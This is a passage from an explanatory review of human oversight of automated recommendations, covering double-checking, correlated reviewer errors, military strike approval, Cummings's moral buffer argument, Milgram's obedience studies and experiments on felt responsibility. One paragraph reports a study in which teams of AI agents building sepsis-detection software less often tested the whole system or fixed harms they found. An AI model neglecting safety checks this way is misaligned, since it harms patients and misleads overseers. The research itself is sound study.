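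Loafing may be only part of the explanation. Students working alone found defects regularly, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Students in the robot group had seen no unmarked defect for 240 pictures, and anyone might become less attentive after finding almost nothing. In either case, the practical problem is that a good first check leaves the second checker little to find. The second check was still useful, since the robot alone would have missed all five defects.

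*Lean back or lean in?* cites earlier research linking social loafing to conditions in which nobody can evaluate people's individual contributions, the task seems to have little value, a co-worker performs well, or their contribution duplicates someone else's. A second reviewer of a reliable system's recommendations can easily face all of these conditions except a task that seems to have little value.

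### Seeing the first checker's answer

Even a diligent second reviewer may miss an error if they know what the first one concluded. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most cases the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second, and these "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

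In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the doctor's original order before comparing it with what the first nurse prepared. In a primed check, the second nurse is told the dose and confirms that the syringe matches it. If the first nurse misread the order, the syringe will match the misread dose, so a primed check can miss the error. Asking only whether a second nurse checked does not distinguish between the two.

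Even an ordinary double check may do some good. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 medications. The original researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically, but it might for a drug that can kill if the dose is wrong.

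In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify trains on the wrong route. Pairs whose members checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no difference.

Working together has advantages in other settings. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have helped staff use the algorithm well. The experiment could not compare teams with individuals directly, but the paper cites studies in which groups using AI made better or fairer decisions than individuals did. Discussion is most likely to help when members know different things about a case, and two people looking for a misrouted train on the same display have little to tell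 each other.

Differences in rank make it harder for reviewers to judge independently. A junior reviewer who objects after a superior has approved must be prepared to say that the superior is wrong. It is easier to assume that the superior knows something that isn't on the screen. A superior who reviews last can justify a quick look because specialists have already reviewed the case.

After two people approve a recommendation, it may be impossible to tell whether the second person judged it independently. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper on organisations of people and AI agents, notes that two people's decisions can match because one copied the other or because each separately made the same error, and that a record of the decisions alone may not show which happened. Two signatures on an approval form record only the decisions, so to distinguish copying from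 separate errors, an organisation would also have to record each person's first judgment and when that person saw the other's.

### Making the same mistake separately

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same error, because some cases mislead almost everyone. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a majority vote improves on individual judgment only if each voter does better than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. In real groups, errors often are highly correlated.

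*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, gives an idea of how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. The researchers formed hypothetical committees by combining diagnoses that people had made separately, so nobody could loaf or defer to a colleague. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. If the members' errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6%, so they achieved only about a third of the expected gain.

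In this study, people who had AI help during the task were more accurate than people without it, and their remaining errors were more varied. Sharing an AI assistant therefore does not have to make people's errors less independent, though it can if they all accept the same wrong output.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested whether having a person and an AI answer separately leads to better decisions than the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's answer and then decides. When the separate answers agree, that answer stands, and when they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method by combining answers that people had given without AI, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos.

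The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain came from the cases in which the AI was right, which made up 77% of the total. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. In disputes where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided against it only 47% of the time, close to chance. By comparison, people who reached the right answer themselves before seeing contrary AI advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

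The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so they could not have been deferring to it. They went wrong because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Separating reviewers prevents copying and deference, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by a hard case, such as a blurred image.

The result also depends on how the procedure combines the answers. Berger's group used a majority vote, so a person who correctly disagreed with the AI could be overruled by a tiebreaker who made the same mistake as the AI. Letting a single objection block a recommendation would have prevented that error. This rule catches more wrong recommendations, but it also rejects more correct ones.

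### The arithmetic of adding reviewers

Suppose a recommendation goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. As before, let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepts, and assume it is the same for everyone. Two independent reviewers will both accept *c*² of the wrong recommendations, or 42% if *c* is the 65% from Skitka's first joystick experiment.

If the reviewers tend to go wrong on the same cases, the share that gets through is higher. With a correlation of ρ between their decisions on wrong recommendations, it is

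*c*² + ρ*c*(1 − *c*)

A correlation of 0 means the reviewers are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always decide alike. At a correlation of 0.8, about 60% of wrong recommendations get past both reviewers, only five percentage points fewer than would get past one reviewer alone.

For more than two reviewers, the result depends on why they agree. A simple model is that in a share ρ of cases, something they have in common leads them all to the same decision, such as a misleading summary at the top of the file. In the remaining cases they decide independently. This gives the same result as the formula for two reviewers and extends it to more:

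| Correlation | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Any number, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 42% | 27% | near 0% |
| 0.4 | 65% | 51% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The last column shows the limit of adding people. If most errors have a shared cause, a tenth reviewer will make the same mistake as the first nine. Lowering the correlation between two reviewers' errors from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces missed errors more than adding a third reviewer at 0.8.

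These figures assume that everyone checks as carefully as they would alone. One careful person accepts about 65% of wrong recommendations, and two independent reviewers would do no better if each relaxed enough to accept 81%. At a correlation of 0.8, two reviewers would lose their whole advantage if each accepted only 69%. Loafing on the scale of the Berlin experiments would make such a correlated pair worse than one person working alone.

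Each added reviewer also blocks some good recommendations. If one reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good recommendations, two independent reviewers will reject almost 10% between them. Independence increases this share because the reviewers wrongly reject mostly different cases.

The 65% comes from students pressing buttons, and the correlations are only illustrations. Nobody seems to have published a measured correlation for people reviewing machine nominations. The calculation shows how much the benefit of a second review depends on that correlation, which an organisation is unlikely to know.

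### An analyst, a lawyer and a commander

In an imaginary case, software has linked a phone to a member of an armed group and recommends a strike on the house where the phone is now. An analyst, a military lawyer and a commander must each approve the strike. The group member gave the phone to his cousin a week ago. A different voice can be heard on recordings of recent calls, but these are in another system. All three reviewers see the same file, which contains the phone's location, a chart of its past contacts and a picture of the house.

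The analyst confirms that the phone is in the house. The lawyer considers whether a man with this role is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The commander asks whether the strike is worth making. All three may answer correctly and the strike still kills the cousin, because none of them has asked who is holding the phone.

Dividing the work this way is reasonable, because a lawyer can catch a legal error that an analyst would miss, and the commander has to weigh considerations that neither can settle. But the three approvals are three checks on the same mistake only if all three people look for it. If only the analyst checks the man's identity, and is as reliable as the joystick students were at checking their gauges, 65% of wrong identifications will get through, rather than the 27% that would get past three independent checks of the same reliability.

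Suppose the lawyer and the commander also check the identity, but from the same file. With a correlation of 0.8, the three of them will together pass 57% of wrong identifications. They also have reasons to relax. The analyst knows that two more people will look at the case, and the commander sees that two specialists have already approved it. If each relaxes enough to accept 72% of wrong identifications, the three reviews together are no better than the analyst's careful check alone.

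These figures show why the number of signatures is a poor measure of safety, but they don't describe any particular military, because real approval chains differ in who sees what and in what order.

To be truly independent, reviewers would first need different evidence. At least one would have to consult something the software did not select, such as recordings of recent calls or a new observation of the house. A second chart made from the same phone data would look like confirmation but would contain the same error. Two sources are useful checks on each other when they would go wrong for different reasons.

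That reviewer would also have to judge the man's identity before seeing the machine's conclusion or the others' approvals. The drawback is that early advice can supply knowledge a person lacks, as *Recursive Organization Improvement* notes. A reviewer can avoid most of this loss by recording a first judgment, then reading the advice and explaining any change. A unit that reviews hundreds of nominations a day might have time to do this only for the most doubtful or most dangerous ones.

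Each reviewer would need a specific question to answer and would have to expect others to examine that answer individually. The pairs in Cymek's study became useful under a similar condition. Someone would also have to be responsible for mistakes that none of the questions cover, with the time to look for them and the authority to stop the strike.

Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team than for software built by one agent, though some other models showed almost no gap. Agents in teams less often tested the whole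 system or fixed the harm they found, which the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the whole team a written safety specification worked best. In a second task, recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The study measured what the agents did, so it is not evidence about how responsible people feel.

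An organisation that cannot give each reviewer separate evidence and individual responsibility may be safer with one reviewer who has enough time than with three who rely on one another. Cummings reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, advising designers to involve as few people as possible in a decision to use lethal force.

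## What is the moral buffer argument?

Cummings's advice to involve as few people as possible comes from a broader argument about how weapon interfaces affect their users. It began with the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight with a mouse click. Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, warned that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon could weaken operators' sense of responsibility and lead them to decide too quickly. Cummings (2004), in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, considered weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms, which take people even further out of the decision. The 2006 paper on automation and accountability gives the fullest version of the argument and extends it to medicine.

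### The argument in four steps

Cummings does not number her premises, but the argument has four main steps:

1. A computer interface puts physical and emotional distance between people and the harm they cause.
2. People tend to treat automation as an agent with a will of its own when they can't see how it works, and to accept it as a legitimate authority.
3. They therefore shift some of the responsibility for a decision to the machine, and feel less answerable themselves.
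4. People who feel detached from a harm, or less answerable for it, approve it with less deliberation.

The first step could lead to the fourth without the other two. Someone may think less carefully about a strike because they feel little sympathy for a shape on a screen, even if they regard the computer as only a tool. The second and third steps don't require distance. The argument therefore has two routes to the same conclusion, and evidence for one does not support the other.

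Cummings cautiously concludes that "the possibility exists" that an interface creates a moral buffer. That claim is easy to accept, but it is much harder to show that the effect is common, or large enough to change which strikes people approve.

Cummings expects the moral buffer to matter most for people with the authority to refuse. In older systems, a commander decided to fire and a junior sailor or soldier pressed the button. With weapons that can change target in flight, highly trained operators both judge the target and direct the weapon. Cummings fears that commanders will choose new targets in minutes, without the deliberation that months of planning used to allow.

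Automation bias plays a part in two steps of this argument. At the second step, people who stop checking a system that is usually right may come to treat its recommendations as the default, which gives the system authority. At the fourth step, people who feel less answerable may check less. Here Cummings relies on the 2000 experiment, in which students who had to justify their accuracy made fewer errors. That experiment shows that adding accountability can reduce errors, but it did not test whether an interface makes people feel less accountable.

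A moral buffer and automation bias can also occur separately. A reviewer may feel fully responsible for a killing and still accept a false identification because the software is usually right. Another reviewer may have a moral buffer and feel nothing about the killing, yet make no commission error because they checked every detail and approved a correct target.

Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura. People who morally disengage switch off their self-censure so they can do something reprehensible, for example by thinking of their victims as less than human. (Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, cautions that weaknesses in earlier studies leave some doubt about whether dehumanising people causes violence against them.) Disengagement is a mental process, and a moral buffer comes from an object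 or procedure that makes it easier. An officer who approves a lawful strike through a screen may have a moral buffer without doing anything reprehensible.

Cummings uses "moral buffer" for both the psychological distance and the interface that creates it. This blurs a distinction that is useful to designers, because they can change an interface more easily than a user's conscience.

### Does distance make harm easier?

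For the first step, Cummings draws on Dave Grossman, a military psychologist and former US Army Ranger. Grossman's chart shows that resistance to killing falls steadily with distance, from hand-to-hand combat through rifle range to bombing and artillery. He reports many refusals to kill at close quarters and virtually none at long range. He also describes "mechanical distance", in which a video screen or thermal sight makes the target seem less human.

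The military historian Robert Engen disputes much of the evidence behind Grossman's view that most people have an innate resistance to killing. Grossman relies heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that only 15% to 25% of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Engen explains in *Killing for Their Country* that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the counts needed to support this figure, and that none of his assistants could remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Engen also examined more than 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in soon after combat in the Second World War. When these officers complained about their men's shooting, they usually said the men fired too much. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) concludes more cautiously that it is premature to generalise Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers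 he studied.

This dispute weakens the idea of an innate resistance more than the idea that distance matters. Engen even calls Grossman's work on physical distance "extremely insightful". But if resistance at close range is weaker than Grossman thinks, distance has less resistance to remove. Bomber and artillery crews also differ from a soldier with a bayonet in more than distance. They work in teams and under orders, which Grossman accepts can make killing easier, so distance may not be the main reason they seldom refuse to kill.

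#### What Milgram's figures show

Cummings's other main source is Stanley Milgram's obedience research from the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings reports that 70% of teachers refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was in a remote place.

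The 70% figure belongs to a condition that required physical contact. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the counts from Milgram's own records:

| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to the maximum shock, out of 40 | Teachers who stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, no cries | 26 | 35% |
| In another room, crying out | 25 | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 16 | 60% |
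| In the same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 | 70% |

The correct figure for a learner in sight is therefore 60%. That is still far above 35%, and a gap this large would seldom arise by chance with 40 people in each condition. But hearing the learner's cries made almost no difference, so more signs of a victim's suffering do not always make people hold back.

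In another condition, the learner was in a different room and the teachers could choose the level of shock themselves. Only one of the 40 went to the maximum. Distance seems to have made people less likely to resist an instruction, rather than more inclined to hurt someone. A reviewer is somewhere between following an instruction and choosing freely, because nobody has ordered them to approve, but the machine has proposed a specific strike.

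One of Milgram's conditions, which Cummings does not mention, is closer to an approval system. The participant read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Like a reviewer, they contributed to harm that another person carried out, but a reviewer has more control because they can stop a strike by rejecting it.

Milgram ran his conditions at different times, so something other than distance might explain the differences. A later experiment by Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb avoided this problem by assigning 160 people at random. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 57 of 80 people obeyed every instruction when the learner was in the room, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. More people also obeyed fully with the experimenter in the room (69 of 80) than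 without (59 of 80). The researchers stopped at the tenth instruction for ethical reasons, so their figures are not directly comparable with Milgram's. The results still support the claim that distance from a victim weakens restraint, though most people obeyed even with the learner in the room.

#### From separate rooms to screens

An interface can change how another person appears without changing how far away they are. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments in which people divided money with a partner. They kept more for themselves when the partner's face was blurred, in a photograph or on a video call. These experiments are closer to Cummings's claim than Milgram's are, because only the image changed, but dividing money is very different from approving a strike.

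Direct evidence on killing is scarce because ethical experiments are hard to design. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports on one attempt, in which Abraham Rutchick and colleagues found that people were less reluctant to end another being's life when they were not physically present. These results give the first step of the argument better support than it had in 2006. But participants in these experiments were not asked to check a machine's recommendation, so the results don't show that distance increases commission errors.

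### Do people treat software as an authority and blame it?

Cummings notes that pilots ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight automation. She takes this as a sign that people see a system as an agent when it acts by itself and gives little feedback. But people also say that a car "refuses" to start, and they don't blame the car. A pilot who asks why the automation did something may be trying to regain control of the aircraft, not give up responsibility for it.

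Her evidence that people hold computers responsible comes from *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), which reports interviews with 29 male computer science students about two imaginary computer errors. One error gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and the other led to the rejection of a qualified job applicant. The researchers also varied whether the system worked alone, had an operator with little authority or expertise, or had a qualified person overseeing it.

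Most of the students (83%) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions. Only 21% on average, about six students, consistently blamed the computer for the error, and this share did not vary significantly with the amount of human oversight. Cummings writes that these students "do hold computers at least partially responsible", which makes a minority view sound general.

When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications were that it had played a part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their justifications concerned a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Many of those who blamed the computer may therefore have meant only that it was a cause, and could still have held the doctor fully answerable.

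The interviews also did not ask how responsible the students themselves would feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility can concern who was at fault for a past event or what someone has a duty to do in future. The students judged fault after an accident, whereas Cummings's third step is about how answerable people feel before they approve something.

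Milgram's explanation fits that step well. He thought that his participants saw themselves as the experimenter's subordinates and did not feel fully responsible. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several other explanations that psychologists have proposed, including the social awkwardness of openly defying an authority, surprise at an unexpected role, and a tendency to continue what one has started. Only some of these would apply to a person looking at a screen, because rejecting a computer's recommendation does not offend anyone present.

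*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, a more recent paper, suggests that people feel less responsible when they obey a human's order to give someone a real shock than when they choose freely. This finding may not apply to automated recommendations, which come from a machine and are not orders.

It is also doubtful that the authority has to seem legitimate. When Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, they found no clear effect from moving the experiment from Yale University to a shabby office. In one condition, an apparent fellow participant took charge, and 11 of 20 people still gave the maximum shock. Explicit directions mattered much more, with 49% of people giving the maximum shock when they received them and 12% when they didn't. A machine's specific recommendation might therefore influence people even if they don't see the machine as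 an authority. This would support Cummings's conclusion but make part of her second step unnecessary. All these results call for some caution, because many of Milgram's participants doubted that the set-up was real and the experimenter often departed from the script.

### Life support and a cartoon dog

Cummings gives two examples of how a moral buffer might arise. The first is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment of a seriously ill patient would be futile. Its designers intended it only as an aid to doctors, and its predictions suit groups of patients better than individuals. Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to rely on it because it is usually right, until its advice became the default. A doctor could then say that the computer made the decision to end life support.

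Cummings made up this excuse as an illustration. The process it describes is plausible, but Cummings gives no evidence that any doctor thought this way. The example doesn't depend on distance from the person harmed, because the doctor may be standing at the bedside. If APACHE is a moral buffer, it works entirely through the second and third steps.

Her second example is a missile-planning program based on Microsoft Excel, in which a cheerful cartoon dog offered help. The typical user was a mid-career officer choosing targets and weapons. Cummings argues that such a cute figure could make planning deaths feel harmless. She considers the objection that the dog might relieve the officer's stress, but answers that making the task more fun is the wrong way to do that.

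The cartoon dog is in bad taste, and a designer could reasonably remove it for that reason alone. But it is weak evidence for the moral buffer argument, because nobody compared officers who planned missions with and without it. The designers may not have chosen the dog, since Excel in those years offered one as a standard helper.

### What Cummings advises designers to do

Cummings bases her advice to involve few people on research into social loafing. She suggests that the computer may act as another member of the group, to which people can also shift responsibility. If so, involving fewer people solves only part of the problem, because even someone deciding alone could shift responsibility to the computer.

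This advice also conflicts with another part of Cummings's paper, in which she favours lower levels of automation in changeable situations because doing more of the work keeps operators engaged. With less automation and fewer people, each person has more to do. That workload is practical for an occasional missile strike, but less so for a unit that handles hundreds of nominations a day. She acknowledges that accountability in complex organisations will mostly come from their structure and policies, which interface designers don't control.

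She also advises avoiding features that make a weapon resemble a video game and taking particular care with interfaces that require very quick decisions. Later writers share her concern with design. De Greef and Leveringhaus (2015), in *Design for responsibility*, propose a partnership between operator and machine meant to protect the operator's moral perception. Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, urges the US Air Force to design and test interfaces that keep people responsible for the use of force.

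### Three claims in one term

"Moral buffer" covers three effects that can occur separately and would need different remedies.

| Effect | Cummings's main support | Example of the effect on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from victims | Grossman and Milgram | A gunner fires at a place that a human observer has chosen |
| Deference to a machine | Automation bias and APACHE | A doctor at the bedside follows a computer's prediction |
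| Sharing blame with a machine | Friedman and Millett | An officer checks a target carefully, but feels that the software would be partly at fault for a mistake |

A clearer picture of the people in a building might make them seem more real to a reviewer, but the reviewer could still trust a false label on that picture. Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong might make them defer to it less without making the victims seem more real. Making one named person answerable addresses shared blame, but that person may still lack the evidence to recognise a mistake.

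The distinction also affects what counts as a test of the argument. Grossman's work could be entirely right about distance without giving any reason to think that officers defer to software. If officers do defer to it, they might do so because they think it is accurate rather than because they want to shift the blame.

### A stronger argument from opacity and speed

The political theorist Elke Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Grossman or Milgram. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she argues that people can take moral responsibility only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and decide by their own reasoning, free of undue influence. She argues that AI-supported weapons undermine these conditions because people tend to accept a computer's answer without much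 thought, can't see how it reached that answer, and have too little time to find out.

In one of Schwarz's examples, a human commander orders a strike that seems to put people with darker skin at a disadvantage. An operator may know enough about the commander's background and prejudices to challenge the order. An AI system may have a similar bias because of its training data, but the operator has no comparable knowledge of the system. Schwarz also describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A reviewer who saw only the label "wolf" would not know that the classifier had based it on the snow.

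This argument is stronger than Cummings's in one respect, because it holds even if no one feels less responsible. A reviewer who feels fully accountable may still lack the knowledge and time to make a responsible decision. Schwarz also worries that people who seldom make such decisions themselves will lose the skill over time.

Schwarz's argument applies best to systems that are both opaque and fast. A reviewer who has an hour and can look at evidence the software did not select can discover that a target is wrong without understanding the software. Schwarz doubts that military users will have these conditions, since they want AI largely for its speed. This is a prediction, and armed forces could choose to provide them.

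*Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that modern technology would involve people "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not picture, and would not approve if they could. On this view, a reviewer may know exactly how many people a strike will kill and still fail to grasp what that means.

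### Could distance improve a decision?

The first step of Cummings's argument may be wrong about how distance affects deliberation, because distance could give people the calm they need to think. A frightened soldier may have to fire before finding out who the other person is, whereas a reviewer who is in no danger can wait, look again or ask a colleague, and has no reason to kill in self-defence.

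The massacre at My Lai in 1968 shows that being near victims does not guarantee restraint. American soldiers murdered many Vietnamese civilians, mostly old men, women and children, at close range. As War on the Rocks recounts, Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot circling above the village, saw the killing, landed several times and tried to stop it. Because Thompson could see the victims from the air and went down to them, the case is better evidence that an outsider can resist what a group is doing than that people should judge from far away.

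Safety does not reliably produce restraint either. Engen cites research suggesting that support troops behind the lines, who have less to fear in battle, are more likely than combat troops to commit atrocities against civilians and prisoners. These troops acted face to face, so this is not an example of remote killing, but the finding weakens the assumption that people who are out of danger will judge more humanely.

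Schwarz notes that some drone operators suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder, which would be surprising if a screen simply shielded people from what they do. Operators can be physically distant but emotionally close, since they may watch a person closely before and after a strike from thousands of miles away. However, their distress afterwards doesn't show that they deliberated well before the strike.

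Some military writers consider some psychological protection desirable. *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) argues that service members can fight in good conscience if they trust that their leaders have thought through the ethical issues in designing and using a weapon. This view is humane, and constant anguish is unlikely to improve anyone's judgement. But a reviewer who believes others have settled the ethics may examine each case less carefully, which is the effect Cummings fears.

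Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects the idea that such systems inevitably take control away from people. Wood argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use a system to extend their own will. This argument is persuasive when an officer has chosen a target for good reasons and uses software to guide the missile. It is harder to apply when the software proposes whom to strike. The reviewer must then find independent reasons for the strike before the strike can express the reviewer's own will, and this takes time and evidence that a calm setting alone does not provide.

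## Do automated recommendations make people feel less responsible?

Cummings had no experiment that measured how responsible people feel when they follow a computer's recommendation. In later studies by other researchers, people usually reported feeling less responsible when a machine narrowed their choices, advised them or shared the decision. It is much less clear that this feeling leads people to approve more mistakes.

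### Overseeing a drone with one option left

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather, and an alarm handed control to the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe.

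On the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those the AI left available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a crash to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt that they had understood less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people who had two, four or six actions to choose from.

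Only the single-action group decided more accurately and faster than the others. Its accuracy doesn't show better judgement, because the only action participants could select was the correct one. Greying out two or four actions did not significantly help, perhaps because the AI removed the most unsuitable ones, which people would have avoided anyway.

Participants' lower ratings of their own responsibility were not clearly matched by higher ratings for anyone else. Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility were similar in all groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the paper's results include a significant difference between the single-action and six-action groups. Cummings expected people to shift responsibility to the machine, but these participants may have felt less responsible without shifting responsibility elsewhere.

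Part of the difference may also come from earlier crashes. People with several actions to choose from could crash the drone on any flight by choosing badly, while the single-action group had little chance to do so before the tenth flight. Anyone who was thinking of those earlier crashes had good reason to feel more responsible.

#### How far this resembles approving a nomination

Someone reviewing a target selected by software is in a similar position to the single-action group. They can accept or reject the target but have no other candidate to compare it with. A Maven user can still choose between several weapons, but that choice doesn't affect who is struck.

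The drone overseers could reject every option, but did so in only about 50 of some 2,800 decisions (the paper's discussion gives the total as 44, but its breakdown by group adds up to 50). The single-action group made 22 of these rejections, about 3% of its decisions.

This low rate is not evidence of automation bias, because rejecting could never save the drone. Faas and colleagues call the overseers' right to reject a probable "pseudo-choice", one that cannot improve the outcome. Rejecting a strike, however, can be the right answer, and it leaves the person alive. A reviewer with the time and evidence to find a mistake has a real choice and may therefore feel more responsible than the overseers did, but one whose superior expects every nomination to be approved may feel about as responsible as they did.

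The single-action group also had no chance to make an avoidable commission error. The experiment therefore shows how people feel about a crash they could not prevent, but not whether that feeling makes them careless.

People felt as responsible as usual when they could choose between just two actions. Faas and colleagues see a risk that designers will therefore offer pseudo-choices. For example, adding an obviously unsuitable second target to a reviewer's screen might make the reviewer feel more responsible without giving them any more control.

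### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, tested whether sharing a decision with a computer differs from sharing it with a person. Their 399 participants played for real money. In the simplest version, one person chose between an equal split (€10 each for themselves and a recipient) and an unequal split (€12 for themselves and €2 for the recipient). In the shared versions, two deciders made the choice, and the recipient got the €2 only if both chose the unequal split. The second decider was either another person or a computer that followed the pattern of earlier human choices.

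In Kirchkamp and Strobel's 2018 working paper, people felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they shared the decision with another person than when they decided alone. With a computer partner they felt about 2 points less responsible still, a difference that chance could easily explain. Together, these differences mean that people felt about 16 points less responsible with a computer than alone. The abstract reports no effect on perceived responsibility, but that result compares a computer partner with a human one.

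Sharing the decision therefore seems to matter more than whether the partner is a human or a machine. The effect of partner type is less settled, because an earlier conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported that it strongly influenced perceived responsibility.

Either player alone could prevent the unequal split, just as a reviewer can stop a strike by rejecting it. But the players did not know what their partner had chosen, so they could tell themselves that their own choice might not matter. A reviewer knows that the machine has already nominated the target and that approval will move the strike forward, so the reviewer has less reason to feel only partly responsible.

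Feeling less responsible did not clearly change what the players did. They chose the unequal split somewhat more often when they shared the decision, but the difference was not significant. They also did not expect to feel significantly less guilty about it.

*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found that people who chose to involve an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave less than those who didn't. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to involve the AI, the two groups may have differed from the start. However, people who generally care more about others were more likely to involve it, so the lower giving was probably not just a result of selfish people preferring the AI.

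### Measuring the sense of agency

People may rate their own responsibility in whatever way makes them look good, so many researchers also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing things to happen through one's own actions. The sense of agency differs from felt accountability. Someone who knocks over a glass in an empty house may feel that they made it fall without feeling answerable to anybody.

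The usual indirect measure of a person's sense of agency relies on an illusion called intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain, moved their finger. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds and the person estimates 380, the binding is 120 milliseconds. Researchers take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

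Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with 13 people who steered a simulated aircraft around other traffic. The amount of automation varied:

| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Machine | Person | Person |
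| Third | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Highest | Machine | Machine | Machine |

At each step up, people judged the delay between the command and its result to be longer and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre.

The third level is the closest to approving a recommendation. The person pressed the same button as at the lowest level but had a weaker sense of agency, so making the final press is apparently not enough to preserve it. But the machine did more of the work at each higher level, so the weaker feeling was accurate rather than an illusion created by the interface.

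The number of alternatives matters too. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and automated systems, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency weakened as they had fewer alternatives and was weakest with only one. The drone overseers' ratings, by contrast, fell only when a single action remained.

#### Giving and obeying orders

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied what happens to the sense of agency when one person decides and another acts. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a real and painful electric shock. In some rounds the agent chose freely and earned €0.05 for each shock. In others the commander chose and gave the order, and both earned the money.

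Agents rated themselves 89% responsible when they chose freely and 41% responsible under orders. They also judged the delay between their action and its outcome to be longer under orders (487 milliseconds, compared with 437 when they chose freely), which suggests a weaker sense of agency.

The two measures gave different results for the commanders, who rated themselves about 82% responsible but estimated almost the same delay whether they gave the orders or just watched. A reviewer is more like the commander than the agent, because a reviewer decides on a strike that someone else carries out. Reviewers might therefore sincerely call themselves responsible while having little sense that they acted.

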